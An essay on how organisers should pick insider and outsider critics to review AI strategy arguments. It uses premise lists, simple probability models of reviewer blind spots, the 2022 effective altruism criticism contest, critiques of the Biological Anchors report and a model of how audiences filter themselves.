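# Choosing Critics for AI Strategy Arguments: Community Insiders or Outsiders

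## AI strategy arguments and the two kinds of critic

An AI strategy argument is a chain of reasoning from claims about the future of artificial intelligence to a conclusion about risk, timing or what to do. People use them to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, to forecast when very capable systems will arrive, or to choose among ways of reducing the danger. A good deal of money depends on these arguments. From January 2024 the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder).

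Here is an invented example.

1. By 2030, AI systems will do most AI research.
2. From then on, AI systems will gain capability faster than researchers learn to control them.
3. Systems that capable and that poorly controlled could permanently take power from people.
4. A treaty capping the size of training runs would buy at least five years for safety research.

Conclusion: anyone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should spend mainly on campaigning for the treaty.

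Each numbered line is a premise, a claim that the argument needs and a critic could reject. Events will settle premise 1 by 2030. They will settle premise 4 only if governments sign the treaty, and the test of premise 3 would be the catastrophe itself. Even hindsight may not resolve the disagreement, because if governments signed the treaty and no catastrophe followed, campaigners would credit the treaty and sceptics would say the danger had never existed.

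In the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told a conference of effective altruists (the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding) that people trying to influence the long-run future get very weak feedback, because that future hasn't happened yet. Neel Nanda argued in *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* that a researcher who thrives on constant feedback from experiments may form a bad view of strategy and never correct it, because no single piece of evidence is strong enough to force the correction.

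Short-run premises are a partial exception. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, including experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in tournaments on short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had been resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. These results are useful evidence about premises like the first one above, but not about the premises on control or treaties.

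So critics have to do much of the work that events do elsewhere. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that shows where their work enters. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the author's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The author's estimate gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds. Suppose a report puts that chance at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a fatal flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction lowers confident predictions of doom. If an author arrives at 90%, and a reader sees a 30% chance of a serious flaw and a 10% risk if the flaw is there, the reader's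 estimate should be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. A critic can mostly contribute information about P(A), the chance that the argument holds.

### Agreement and knowledge

An insider is a critic who belongs to the community that produced the argument and knows its literature. An outsider comes from another field or community, and may be an academic, a policy specialist or a generalist forecaster. The distinction is a matter of degree, and it combines agreement with knowledge, which the organiser of a review should measure separately. Agreement is how many of the premises the critic accepted beforehand, and knowledge is how well the critic could restate the argument, with its definitions and its defenders' usual replies.

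In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain terms from the safety literature and how far they agreed with nine statements. One term was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not having read the literature. That may be so, but people who are already worried may also read more about the risks, and a one-off survey can't separate the two explanations.

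All four combinations of agreement and knowledge occur. The safety researchers in Field's survey mostly knew the terms and shared the worry. Many sceptics knew little. Of respondents less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well.

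The uninformed sympathiser gets less attention but was common in this sample. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% of them were concerned without knowing one of the main arguments for concern. In addition, 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation, which is roughly what the theory predicts. Even a few such respondents are enough to show that people can hold the concern without knowing the argument, but these percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole profession, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

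Ben Garfinkel was, at least in part, another kind of critic, the informed dissenter. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed him in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, when he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its director, Nick Bostrom, had written *Superintelligence*, the fullest version of the classic case for AI risk. Garfinkel found that case convincing at first but came to doubt several steps, though he still wanted the field of AI safety to grow. One step was the inference that because most possible goals would give an AI dangerous subgoals, the AI that people actually build will probably have them. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody predicts open windows, because engineers don't choose designs at random. To make that objection, he had to know that the argument included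 this step and be willing to doubt it.

The philosopher David Thorstad is a critic from further outside the community. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" and "Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk", he disputes particular steps in the insiders' reasoning.

A critic can probably learn an AI strategy argument without joining the community that defends it. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that people can learn to understand a field through long conversation with its practitioners, without doing the work themselves. They call this interactional expertise. Collins, a sociologist, spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, and in 2000 he had a heated technical argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the team understood noise well enough to build its largest machines. Collins and Evans write about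 practice rather than belief, but if conversation can teach people physics they have never done, it can presumably teach them an argument they don't accept. They concede that the strong form of their thesis, that such a person could talk as fluently as any practitioner, is hard to prove or refute. They also suspect that the fluency fades without fresh contact, so a critic who last read the AI risk literature ten years ago may know an argument that its defenders have since replaced.

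### What a critic can find

The treaty argument could go wrong in at least five ways, and they call for different critics.

| Kind of error | How it might occur in the treaty argument | Who is well placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculation or code | The author gives the premises 80%, 70%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the ones before, forgets the last and reports 28% instead of 17% | Any careful reader with access to the working |
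| Gap between text and model | The text speaks of "most AI research", while the spreadsheet counts the share of code that AI writes | Someone who knows the argument well enough to compare the two, usually an insider |
| False premise | Governments sign the treaty and evade the cap within a year | Someone who doubts the premise and knows its subject, such as an arms-control specialist |
| Missing consideration | The cap drives training into secret military projects | Someone from a field where the same thing has happened |
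| Badly framed question | The author asks which campaign to fund, when donors could also save their money for later | Someone with no stake in the original question |

Real cases are easier to find in physics and engineering, where the record is better. Ord and colleagues cite the Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's was written for metric ones. Whether readers agree with a conclusion hardly matters for catching this kind of error, except that readers who like the conclusion have less reason to check the calculation.

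The error in Castle Bravo, the American nuclear test of 1954, is closer to a gap between text and model. The designers understood the relevant theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Only someone who knew the theory and also examined the model could have caught the omission.

When Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, he wrongly assumed that the planet had no unknown source of heat. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, so no critic could have identified the mistake. A critic could still have asked how much the estimate would change if there were another source of heat.

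There is a better-documented case of critics finding a missing consideration. Physicists defended the safety of a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, partly by observing that equally violent collisions happen all the time in nature and that the Earth and Moon are still here. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in this argument. Observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, so we would find the Earth intact even in a universe where such disasters were common. They corrected the argument, and the estimated risk stayed below one in a trillion per year. Bostrom was a philosopher who had specialised in this kind of reasoning about observers. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that missing considerations tend to come from a neighbouring field.

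The best example of a critic correcting a framing error is an exception to the table, because the critic was an insider. Garfinkel's 2018 talk examined a popular argument for working on AI, which holds that the long-run future matters most, that technology will reshape it, and that AI will probably reshape it more than other technologies. He largely granted these premises but denied that the conclusion followed. People had been asking which technology would matter most, when they needed to know where effort could change the outcome. Someone in England in 1780 who cared about people alive today could have done very little to make industrialisation go better for them. The table's matching of critics to errors is therefore only a tendency.

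### Objections and votes

An organiser can ask the same critic for objections and for a vote, meaning a verdict or a probability. Other people can check the reasons in an objection no matter who raised it, but a vote's worth depends on how reliable the critic is and how the organiser picked the voters.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* shows the difference between counting critics as votes and using them as sources of objections. For this paper, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to locate and test their disagreement. It had 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant domains, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If these forecasts are counted as votes, the result depends on how they are combined. The ordinary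 average of the two figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which gives small probabilities more weight, is about 1.5%. An organiser who invited three concerned experts for every sceptic would get an ordinary average of 15% without learning anything new about AI. If the same people are used as sources of objections, they can look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main claim. A good crux is useful whichever side proposes it.

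It is also unclear whose judgement deserves much weight. Nanda warns that a strong research record is only weak evidence of good strategic judgement, and the tournament results so far cover only the near term. A critic doesn't need such credentials to raise a sound objection. For example, an arms-control historian can refute premise 4 of the treaty argument without anyone needing to know the historian's probability of doom. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, holds that a scientific community must hear criticism from all relevant points of view, but that this does not give every individual equal authority on every matter.

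Authors can also answer objections, but the right of reply (the rules on whether, when and where an author may answer a critic) is little use when the critic has submitted only a number.

### The dilemma

Insiders rarely examine beliefs they haven't noticed they hold. Longino worries about assumptions that dominate a community by their "commonality or invisibility", and the physicists preparing the Large Hadron Collider had one. Ord and colleagues found no theoretical paper that treated black holes made in the collider as a hazard, mainly because the papers all presupposed that such holes would evaporate at once. That assumption may well be true, but for years nobody writing those papers had thought to ask what would happen if it weren't. Then two physicists suggested using colliders to test whether black holes do evaporate, and critics began to ask how anybody could rest the safety of the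 machine on the theory it might test. A later analysis added safety arguments that would hold even if the black holes didn't evaporate.

A shared blind spot is an error that all members of a group tend to miss for the same reason. Adding reviewers from the same group doesn't solve the problem. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of missing an error, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, that figure can be as high as 50%.

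The publication Transformer describes AI safety funders and researchers who work in the same few buildings, date one another and publish on their own forums, in a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". They have a reason for skipping outside review, which is that the field moves quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. There is probably also a selection effect, because people who found the premises absurd mostly never joined the field and so are not among the insiders judging its arguments.

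Outsiders can easily doubt an argument's premises, but they may not know what those premises are. Someone who hasn't learned the argument will fill the gap with the nearest thing they do know. The result is a misreading, an objection to a claim that the author did not make and does not need. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one expert named the idea that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in the movies. Instrumental convergence requires neither consciousness nor malice, only that a system with almost any goal does better at it if nobody switches the system off. Refuting the film plot therefore does not change P(A).

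Outsiders also have little reason to do the reading. Garfinkel observed in 2018 that sceptical AI researchers generally would not take the time to work through the literature and explain where they disagreed, while doubters without technical training worried about sounding ignorant. Authors come to expect the kind of criticism they usually get. An author who has often heard outsiders compare the argument to a film plot may well assume that an outsider who knows why treaties fail is making the same objection.

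## Listing the premises and finding who doubts each one

An organiser can guard against blind spots and misreadings by listing the argument's premises before approaching critics. The list shows what counts as an objection and helps the organiser find people who might raise one.

The list should include premises that the author never stated. One way to find them is to suppose that every stated premise is true and then look for a way the conclusion could still be false. In the treaty argument, all four stated premises could be true, and governments might still decide whether to sign for reasons unrelated to campaign spending. Donations would then achieve nothing, so the argument also needs the premise that donations make the treaty more likely. It needs at least three other unstated premises: that capability depends on the size of training runs, since otherwise a cap wouldn't slow it; that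 researchers would use the extra years well; and that no other use of the money would reduce the risk more.

The organiser then asks each candidate critic which premises they already accept. For an invented shortlist of three, the answers might look like this.

| Premise | Safety researcher | Arms-control historian | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do most AI research by 2030 | accepts | no view | doubts |
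| Capability then outruns control | accepts | no view | no view |
| Poorly controlled systems could take power for good | accepts | no view | doubts |
| A treaty capping training runs buys five years | accepts | doubts | no view |
| Unstated: capability depends on the size of training runs | doubts | no view | accepts |
| Unstated: researchers make good use of the five years | accepts | no view | doubts |
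| Unstated: donations make the treaty more likely | accepts | doubts | doubts |
| Unstated: no other spending reduces the risk more | no view | no view | doubts |

Nobody on the shortlist doubts that AI capability will grow faster than our ability to control it, even though the list looks varied, so all three critics could review the argument carefully without testing that premise. The organiser needs a fourth critic, perhaps an engineer at an AI company who thinks more capable systems are easier to control. A second safety researcher with the same answers as the first wouldn't help. But dropping the safety researcher, who is the insider on the list, would leave another gap, because neither of the other two doubts that capability depends on the size of training runs.

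Critics who accept a premise can still check whether the conclusion follows from it, but they have little reason to ask whether the premise is true. Acceptance comes in degrees, though. A critic who gives a premise a 70% probability may well change their mind during the review, while one who gives it 99% probably won't. It is therefore better to ask critics how probable they think each premise is than whether they accept it, and to do so before they read the argument.

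Critics can also attack a premise they believe, as members of a red team do when their job is to find the strongest case against a plan. This is better than leaving the premise unchallenged, but a critic who finds every objection weak will probably stop looking sooner than one who thinks the premise is false.

### What a doubter adds

A simple calculation shows how one doubter can be worth more than several better-informed believers. The numbers are invented. Suppose the argument contains one flaw. With probability s, the flaw lies in a blind spot that all insiders share, and none of them finds it. Otherwise each insider finds it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n insiders all miss it is

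s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n

If s is 0.6 and p is 0.5, six insiders all miss the flaw with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^6, or 61%. A hundred insiders would still all miss it 60% of the time.

Three of the six could instead be outsiders who don't share the blind spot but know the argument less well, so that each has only a 15% chance of finding the flaw. There is a 65% chance that all three remaining insiders miss it and a 61% chance (0.85^3) that all three outsiders do, so the whole panel misses it 40% of the time (0.65 × 0.61).

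The exchange makes the panel more likely to miss errors that insiders can easily see. For a slip in the code, s is 0, and the same exchange raises the chance of missing it from 1.6% to 7.7%.

| Panel of six | Chance of missing a flaw when s = 0.6 | Chance of missing a coding slip, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 insiders | 61% | 1.6% |
| 5 insiders, 1 outsider | 52% | 2.7% |
| 3 insiders, 3 outsiders | 40% | 7.7% |
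| 1 insider, 5 outsiders | 35% | 22% |
| 6 outsiders | 38% | 38% |

Most of the benefit of adding outsiders comes early. The first outsider reduces the chance of missing the hidden flaw by nine percentage points and raises the chance of missing the slip by only one. Even on the hidden flaw, a panel with one insider does slightly better than a panel with none.

The result does not depend much on how good the outsiders are at finding the flaw. With s at 0.6, three outsiders improve the panel even if each has only a 3% chance of finding it. With the other numbers unchanged, swapping three insiders for three outsiders also improves the panel at lower values of s, as long as s is above about 0.14.

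The result depends far more on whether the outsiders escape the blind spot. If the same assumption blinds everyone, the mixed panel misses the flaw 63% of the time, slightly more often than six insiders do. An economist who has never questioned the premise is an outsider only by profession, and the premise list is meant to reveal this.

Outsiders can also fail together. Suppose that half the time all three misread the argument in the same way and find nothing, and that otherwise each has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. Each still finds it 15% of the time on average, but the panel now misses it 44% of the time instead of 40%, which is a fairly small loss. A more serious problem is that the formula counts a flaw as found as soon as one critic finds it. In practice, somebody then has to recognise the sound objection among the unsound ones, and if only insiders sort the objections, they may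 reject it because of the same blind spot.

### The 2022 criticism contest

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) announced the effective altruism movement's Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which offered prizes for criticism of the movement. Anyone could enter, and the prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed. Judges would consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. They would also look for seven qualities: critical, important, constructive, transparent, aware of existing replies, novel and focused. At least eight of the 13 people on the original panel worked for organisations in the movement or sat on their boards. The contest received 341 entries, and 31 of them won a total of $120,000.

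Before the deadline, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the call took the movement's foundations as given. He listed 21 assumptions, including utilitarianism, a preference for what people can measure, and the belief that it is good to convert others. He agreed with a few, such as that human extinction would be extremely bad, but strongly disagreed with most.

Mowshowitz drew his evidence from a close reading of the call's criteria, which asked for constructive entries that, where possible, recommended a specific, realistic action or change of belief. He objected that finding a failure is a different job from repairing it, and that people who feel obliged to bring a solution often keep quiet about the problem. He also thought a panel of insiders would discourage anyone with unwelcome news, although he granted that only insiders can say whether an entry has changed their minds.

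The wording of the call is more welcoming than Mowshowitz made it sound. Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that broad criticisms were welcome and pointed entrants to moral questions as well as empirical ones. Mowshowitz accepted that the text didn't literally state the message he took from it, and said the tone conveyed it. The judges gave his essay an honourable mention and $1,000, though many of them rejected his list of assumptions. One panellist guessed that entries questioning the movement's foundations tended to have the least practical recommendations. If so, a criterion that favours practical recommendations will count against fundamental criticism even when no judge intends it.

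A later critic read summaries of the 31 winning entries and counted only four that criticised effective altruism itself. The rest dealt with particular claims, methods or organisations. This fits Mowshowitz's prediction but is weak evidence for it. The count excludes Lukas Gloor's $20,000 winner, which rejected the usual search for an objective ranking of populations and so came close to the first item on Mowshowitz's list. Two of the four also won $5,000 second prizes, so the judges did not confine them to the bottom tier. The main weakness is that the count leaves out the other 310 entries, so it can't show whether the judges passed over fundamental criticism or rarely received it. One judge, a leftist who rejects consequentialism, remarked that the movement's loudest online critics hadn't taken part, and wondered why anyone would help improve a movement they wanted to disappear.

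The contest also came close to challenging a premise that soon failed, that the movement could rely on its largest donors. One entry argued that effective altruists had a conflict of interest in how they talked about Bankman-Fried. It won no prize, but a panellist listed it among entries that had just missed out or deserved more attention. After the results came out, a reader asked why the movement was so incurious about where Bankman-Fried's fortune had come from. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The entry had not predicted fraud, and it is easy with hindsight to pick one good warning out of 341 entries. Still, the reader's question required no special expertise, and the people best placed to pursue it were spending his money.

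### Sweeping and specific criticism

Mowshowitz thought the movement invited narrow criticism to avoid the fundamental kind. Scott Alexander argued almost the reverse in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), saying that institutions enjoy sweeping criticism but that specific criticism starts fights.

Alexander's main example was his own profession, psychiatry. Psychiatrists fill their annual conference with talks about racism and bias in psychiatry, and they cheerfully agree with the speakers. But they get offended, he wrote, when asked why they prescribe esketamine for stubborn depression instead of ordinary ketamine. The complaint about racism doesn't accuse anyone in particular, while the question about esketamine implies that the psychiatrists being asked are failing their patients and ought to learn about another drug.

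Alexander found the same contrast within effective altruism. Nuño Sempere had entered a review of about $200 million in criminal justice grants by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He concluded that these grants did less good than the funder's grants in global health and development. Readers argued over the calculations and over whether Sempere had been fair to identifiable people. Alexander compared this with a post urging the movement to be less individualistic. He could have predicted its conclusion before reading it, the post threatened nobody's status, and it was hard to say what anyone should do in response.

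Alexander admitted that movements sometimes need to replace their foundations, but he doubted that anyone can produce a replacement on demand. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit differed from the prediction of Newton's theory of gravity by about forty arc-seconds a century. Small anomalies like this helped lead to a new theory, not complaints that Newton's was inelegant. On this view, a hundred reviews like Sempere's would do more to reveal a fundamental error than the same number of essays about fundamentals.

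Mowshowitz replied that the psychiatrists were putting on a performance, and that the same talks would suit any profession's conference (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He expected people there to look oddly at anyone who seriously questioned psychiatry as a whole, and to find a way to ignore them.

Both are probably right about the cases they have in mind. Psychiatrists can applaud a vague attack on their foundations because it doesn't require them to do anything. But an objection can be both specific and foundational, and neither of Alexander's examples is. A premise list makes such objections easier to write, because the organiser can ask critics to name the premise they reject, explain why, and say what happens to the conclusion without that premise. "Donations won't make the treaty more likely, because governments sign arms treaties when their generals stop wanting the weapons" meets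 that standard, whether or not it is true, while "The authors think too individualistically" is too vague. The organiser shouldn't also demand a better plan, for the reason Mowshowitz gave.

Alexander's observation is also a reason for organisers to be careful about letting authors choose their critics, because an author may sincerely welcome a critic whose objections are so general that the author doesn't have to change anything in response.

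### The premise that failed in Biological Anchors

Jennifer Lin won $20,000 in the 2022 contest for criticism that was both fundamental and specific. She criticized Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system from comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities. She then estimated how quickly the available computation was growing, allowing for better algorithms, and when it would be enough. Her median date was around 2052. Many people relied on the report. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, mention a 2023 survey in which it was the second most cited basis for views on timelines, after people's own "inside view".

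Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) questioned the premise that the AI architectures of the time could scale up to general intelligence. It also questioned Cotra's evolution anchor, which puts the computation required at the total that animals' nervous systems have performed since they first evolved. Cotra treated this as a rough upper limit, reasoning that researchers could search for intelligence as evolution did if all else failed. Lin replied that nobody knew how to specify a range of designs that was small enough to search and included one that would work.

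In the comments under *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, a reader proposed that the dispute came down to the probability that the brain has some "special sauce" that current algorithms lack and that an imitation of evolution would fail to find. By the reader's account, Lin put this probability at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, while the reader thought even 5% was generous. Lin agreed with this description and said she would like to see more work on estimating it. A review that helps locate a disagreement this precisely can be very useful, even if nobody changes their mind.

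The judges thought that if the report's forecasts were misleading, Lin's objections might well be the reason. By 2026 there was enough evidence to check. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the report and its critics and found that the forecast had been misleading in the other direction. AI was arriving much sooner than Cotra had expected, and scaling had mostly kept working.

The worst error was in the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra assumed they would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, the model had effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

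An error in a growth rate compounds. If effective computation has to increase by twelve orders of magnitude, that takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. The evolution anchor attracted many critics because it looked so strange. Ahuja and Schmidt spent two months on it and proposed an upper limit of 2 × 10^40 operations instead of Cotra's 10^41. At Cotra's growth rate, however, that fivefold reduction brings forward the date at which anyone could perform that much computation by only about 15 months, and the evolution anchor was just one of six.

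Few critics had focused on algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned them almost as an aside, after noticing that Cotra's estimate of their progress came mainly from one paper about image classifiers and that she had said she spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, argued that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed, with the computation needed for a given result halving every 1.3 to 1.6 years rather than every 2 to 3.5. The true figure was about eight months, so his estimate was also too slow. His critique drew one comment on the movement's forum.

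This case is evidence that the most valuable critics don't always reject an argument's foundations. Lin attacked a central premise that has held up so far. The critics who came closest to the real flaw knew the model well and largely worked within it, and Cotra herself had told readers where her evidence was weakest. One forecast can't prove this, and Alexander, who has a favorable view of this kind of forecasting, chose which critiques to count as good. Still, the case suggests adding two columns to the premise list, one for how much evidence the author has for each premise and one for how far the conclusion moves if the premise is wrong. A premise with little evidence and a large effect on the conclusion needs a critic even if nobody on the shortlist doubts it.

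### How far the judges moved

Open Philanthropy (2023) held a contest for challenges to its own views on AI, offering $225,000 for six essays. Each essay had to address one of two questions. The first was the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, with AGI roughly meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The second was the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. A panel of employees judged the essays, giving 67% of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs about these questions and 33% to whether it clarified the underlying concepts.

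The funder kept the judges' names secret but published the range of their starting probabilities, about 10% to 45% for AGI and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The 2022 contest published nothing similar. The ranges were useful because they showed entrants roughly what the judges believed, though not which premises those beliefs rested on.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named six winners from 135 submissions, and most of the six gave reasons to worry less. One put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, and Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. The forecasters in that tournament turned out to have underestimated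 AI progress.

When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the employees who judged them. He said it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own position.

The judges may have changed their views so little because they already knew the best objections, because they found the essays clear but wrong, or because they held some premises too firmly for any essay to shift. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right, because Schukraft wrote that the judges had found some arguments much more compelling than others but did not say which arguments. Mowshowitz complained in the comments that readers therefore wouldn't know what to do with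 the essays, and that the entrants' and judges' effort would probably be wasted.

In one of the two first-prize essays, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. This is evidence about AI only if expecting such AI raises interest rates and investors have thought seriously about the subject. Readers disputed both premises. Matthew Barnett suggested that investors who expected transformative AI might become more eager to invest, which could push rates down. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious without any analysis that markets weren't expecting AGI, since hardly anyone outside a few small communities took the prospect seriously. Ted Sanders answered that people with a lot of money at stake have a strong incentive to be right, so their indifference is at least some evidence. A judge could have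 given the essay first prize while agreeing with any of them. If the judges had written down a probability for each premise before and after reading, other people could have seen which step had persuaded them.

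## How the pool of critics is filtered before recruitment

A premise list helps an organiser choose among the available critics, but most of them have already sorted themselves by their reaction to the argument. People who found it silly when they first heard it have probably not read the literature, while those who found it convincing may now work in the field. The organiser therefore meets many well-informed believers and many uninformed sceptics, and may conclude that learning about the argument leads people to accept it.

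*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposts an explanation by the economist Philip Trammell of why that conclusion can be wrong. Trammell imagines a person who hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, along with a first round of arguments for it. The person leaves if the arguments seem weak. Otherwise, they raise objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to go on. How strong an argument seems depends on its real strength plus a random error, so the people who stay are partly those whose errors happened to favour the claim. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, which can happen even if most people would reject the claim after hearing the whole case.

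### A ten-step argument

Trammell thinks the effect is worse when the case is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. Suppose 1,000 people listen to a ten-step argument, and 80% of them accept each step, regardless of how they reacted to the others. Then 800 people accept step 1, 640 accept both steps 1 and 2, and about 107 (1,000 × 0.8^10) accept all ten.

The other 893 leave along the way, each at a step that 80% of hearers accept. Believers can therefore truthfully say of any sceptic that most people who considered that objection thought it was wrong. They can also truthfully say that most people who heard the whole argument were convinced, because 107 of the 134 people who hear step 10 accept it. But only 11% of the original audience would accept the argument if everybody stayed to the end.

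Most sceptics hear only the early steps. By the end of step 3, 488 people have left, while only 27 hear step 10 and reject it. Many sceptics would also object to later steps they never hear. The average person would reject two of the ten steps, so someone who leaves at step 1 would on average reject 1.8 of the remaining nine. An insider who answers that person's objection to step 1 has dealt with less than half of the disagreement.

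The example shows that agreement among people who know the argument well is weak evidence for it. It doesn't show that the argument is wrong, because the numbers would be the same if all ten steps were true and each was hard enough that a fifth of the audience got it wrong.

If the organiser picks a review panel of six from the 107 believers, nobody on it doubts any of the ten steps. If six people picked at random from the original 1,000 heard the whole argument, there would be a 74% chance for each step that at least one of them doubted it, so the panel would probably challenge about seven of the ten.

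People's reactions to different steps are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half the audience is easily persuaded and has a 95% chance of accepting each step, while the other half has a 65% chance. Step 1 still persuades 80% of the audience, but far more people accept every step than if everyone had an 80% chance of accepting each one.

| | Independent reactions | Two kinds of hearer |
|---|---|---|
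| People out of 1,000 who accept all ten steps | 107 | 306 |
| Believers among those who hear all ten steps | 80% | 94% |
| Chance that six believers all accept a new step that 80% of the original audience would accept | 26% | 70% |

The last row matters most to an organiser. When reactions are independent, the believers have agreed ten times by luck, and they judge a new premise as critically as anyone else. When there are two kinds of hearer, all but seven of the 306 believers are the easily persuaded kind, so a panel of them will usually accept a new premise. A community can acquire a shared blind spot this way without anyone enforcing a view. In the extreme case, 800 people accept everything and 200 reject everything, so all the sceptics leave at step 1 and nobody who hears the other nine steps doubts them.

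Some evidence suggests that people's reactions to different AI arguments are correlated. Field found that experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and concluded, in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, that believing AGI would happen was roughly a prerequisite for worrying about it. Part of this is logical, since someone who thinks AGI is impossible has no reason to fear it. So these correlations don't prove that insiders are easily persuaded, but they suggest that the version of the example that treats reactions as independent is too simple.

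Noosphere89 also relayed the point that a bad early step reduces criticism of the later ones. If only 20% of the audience accepted step 1, just seven people would hear step 10 and reject it, instead of 27. Charlie Steiner suggested in the comments that people may sample all the arguments at different rates and then lose patience with the whole subject, though he thought this would make little difference. It would at least spread the sceptics' objections more evenly over the steps.

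### Counting arguments and judging replies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thought a similar filter affects which arguments exist at all. He wrote that a small but intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about the dangers of AGI, and that no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. One of his forecasting colleagues compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so the defenders have answers to all the common objections, and their opponents often don't know those answers exist. Likewise, someone whose first reaction is that AI risk is below one in a million will probably work on something else. The colleague expected such people's objections to be fairly easy to rebut today, but thought the objections might be much better if those people spent years on them.

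Surveys of philosophers show the same pattern. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites a survey in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. If studying the arguments for God had produced this gap, many of the theists should have started out as unbelievers. In De Cruz's own survey of 139 philosophers of religion, only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. The most common motive for entering the field was religious identity or experience.

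Most of the majority apparently held their view before they studied the arguments professionally. The respondents were volunteers, though, and the sample leaves out people who quit the field. AI safety also differs in that hardly anyone grows up believing in instrumental convergence, so more of its members must have been persuaded as adults, which is the stage that Trammell's model describes. An organiser can learn something about this by asking insiders, as De Cruz did, what they believed at first and what changed their minds.

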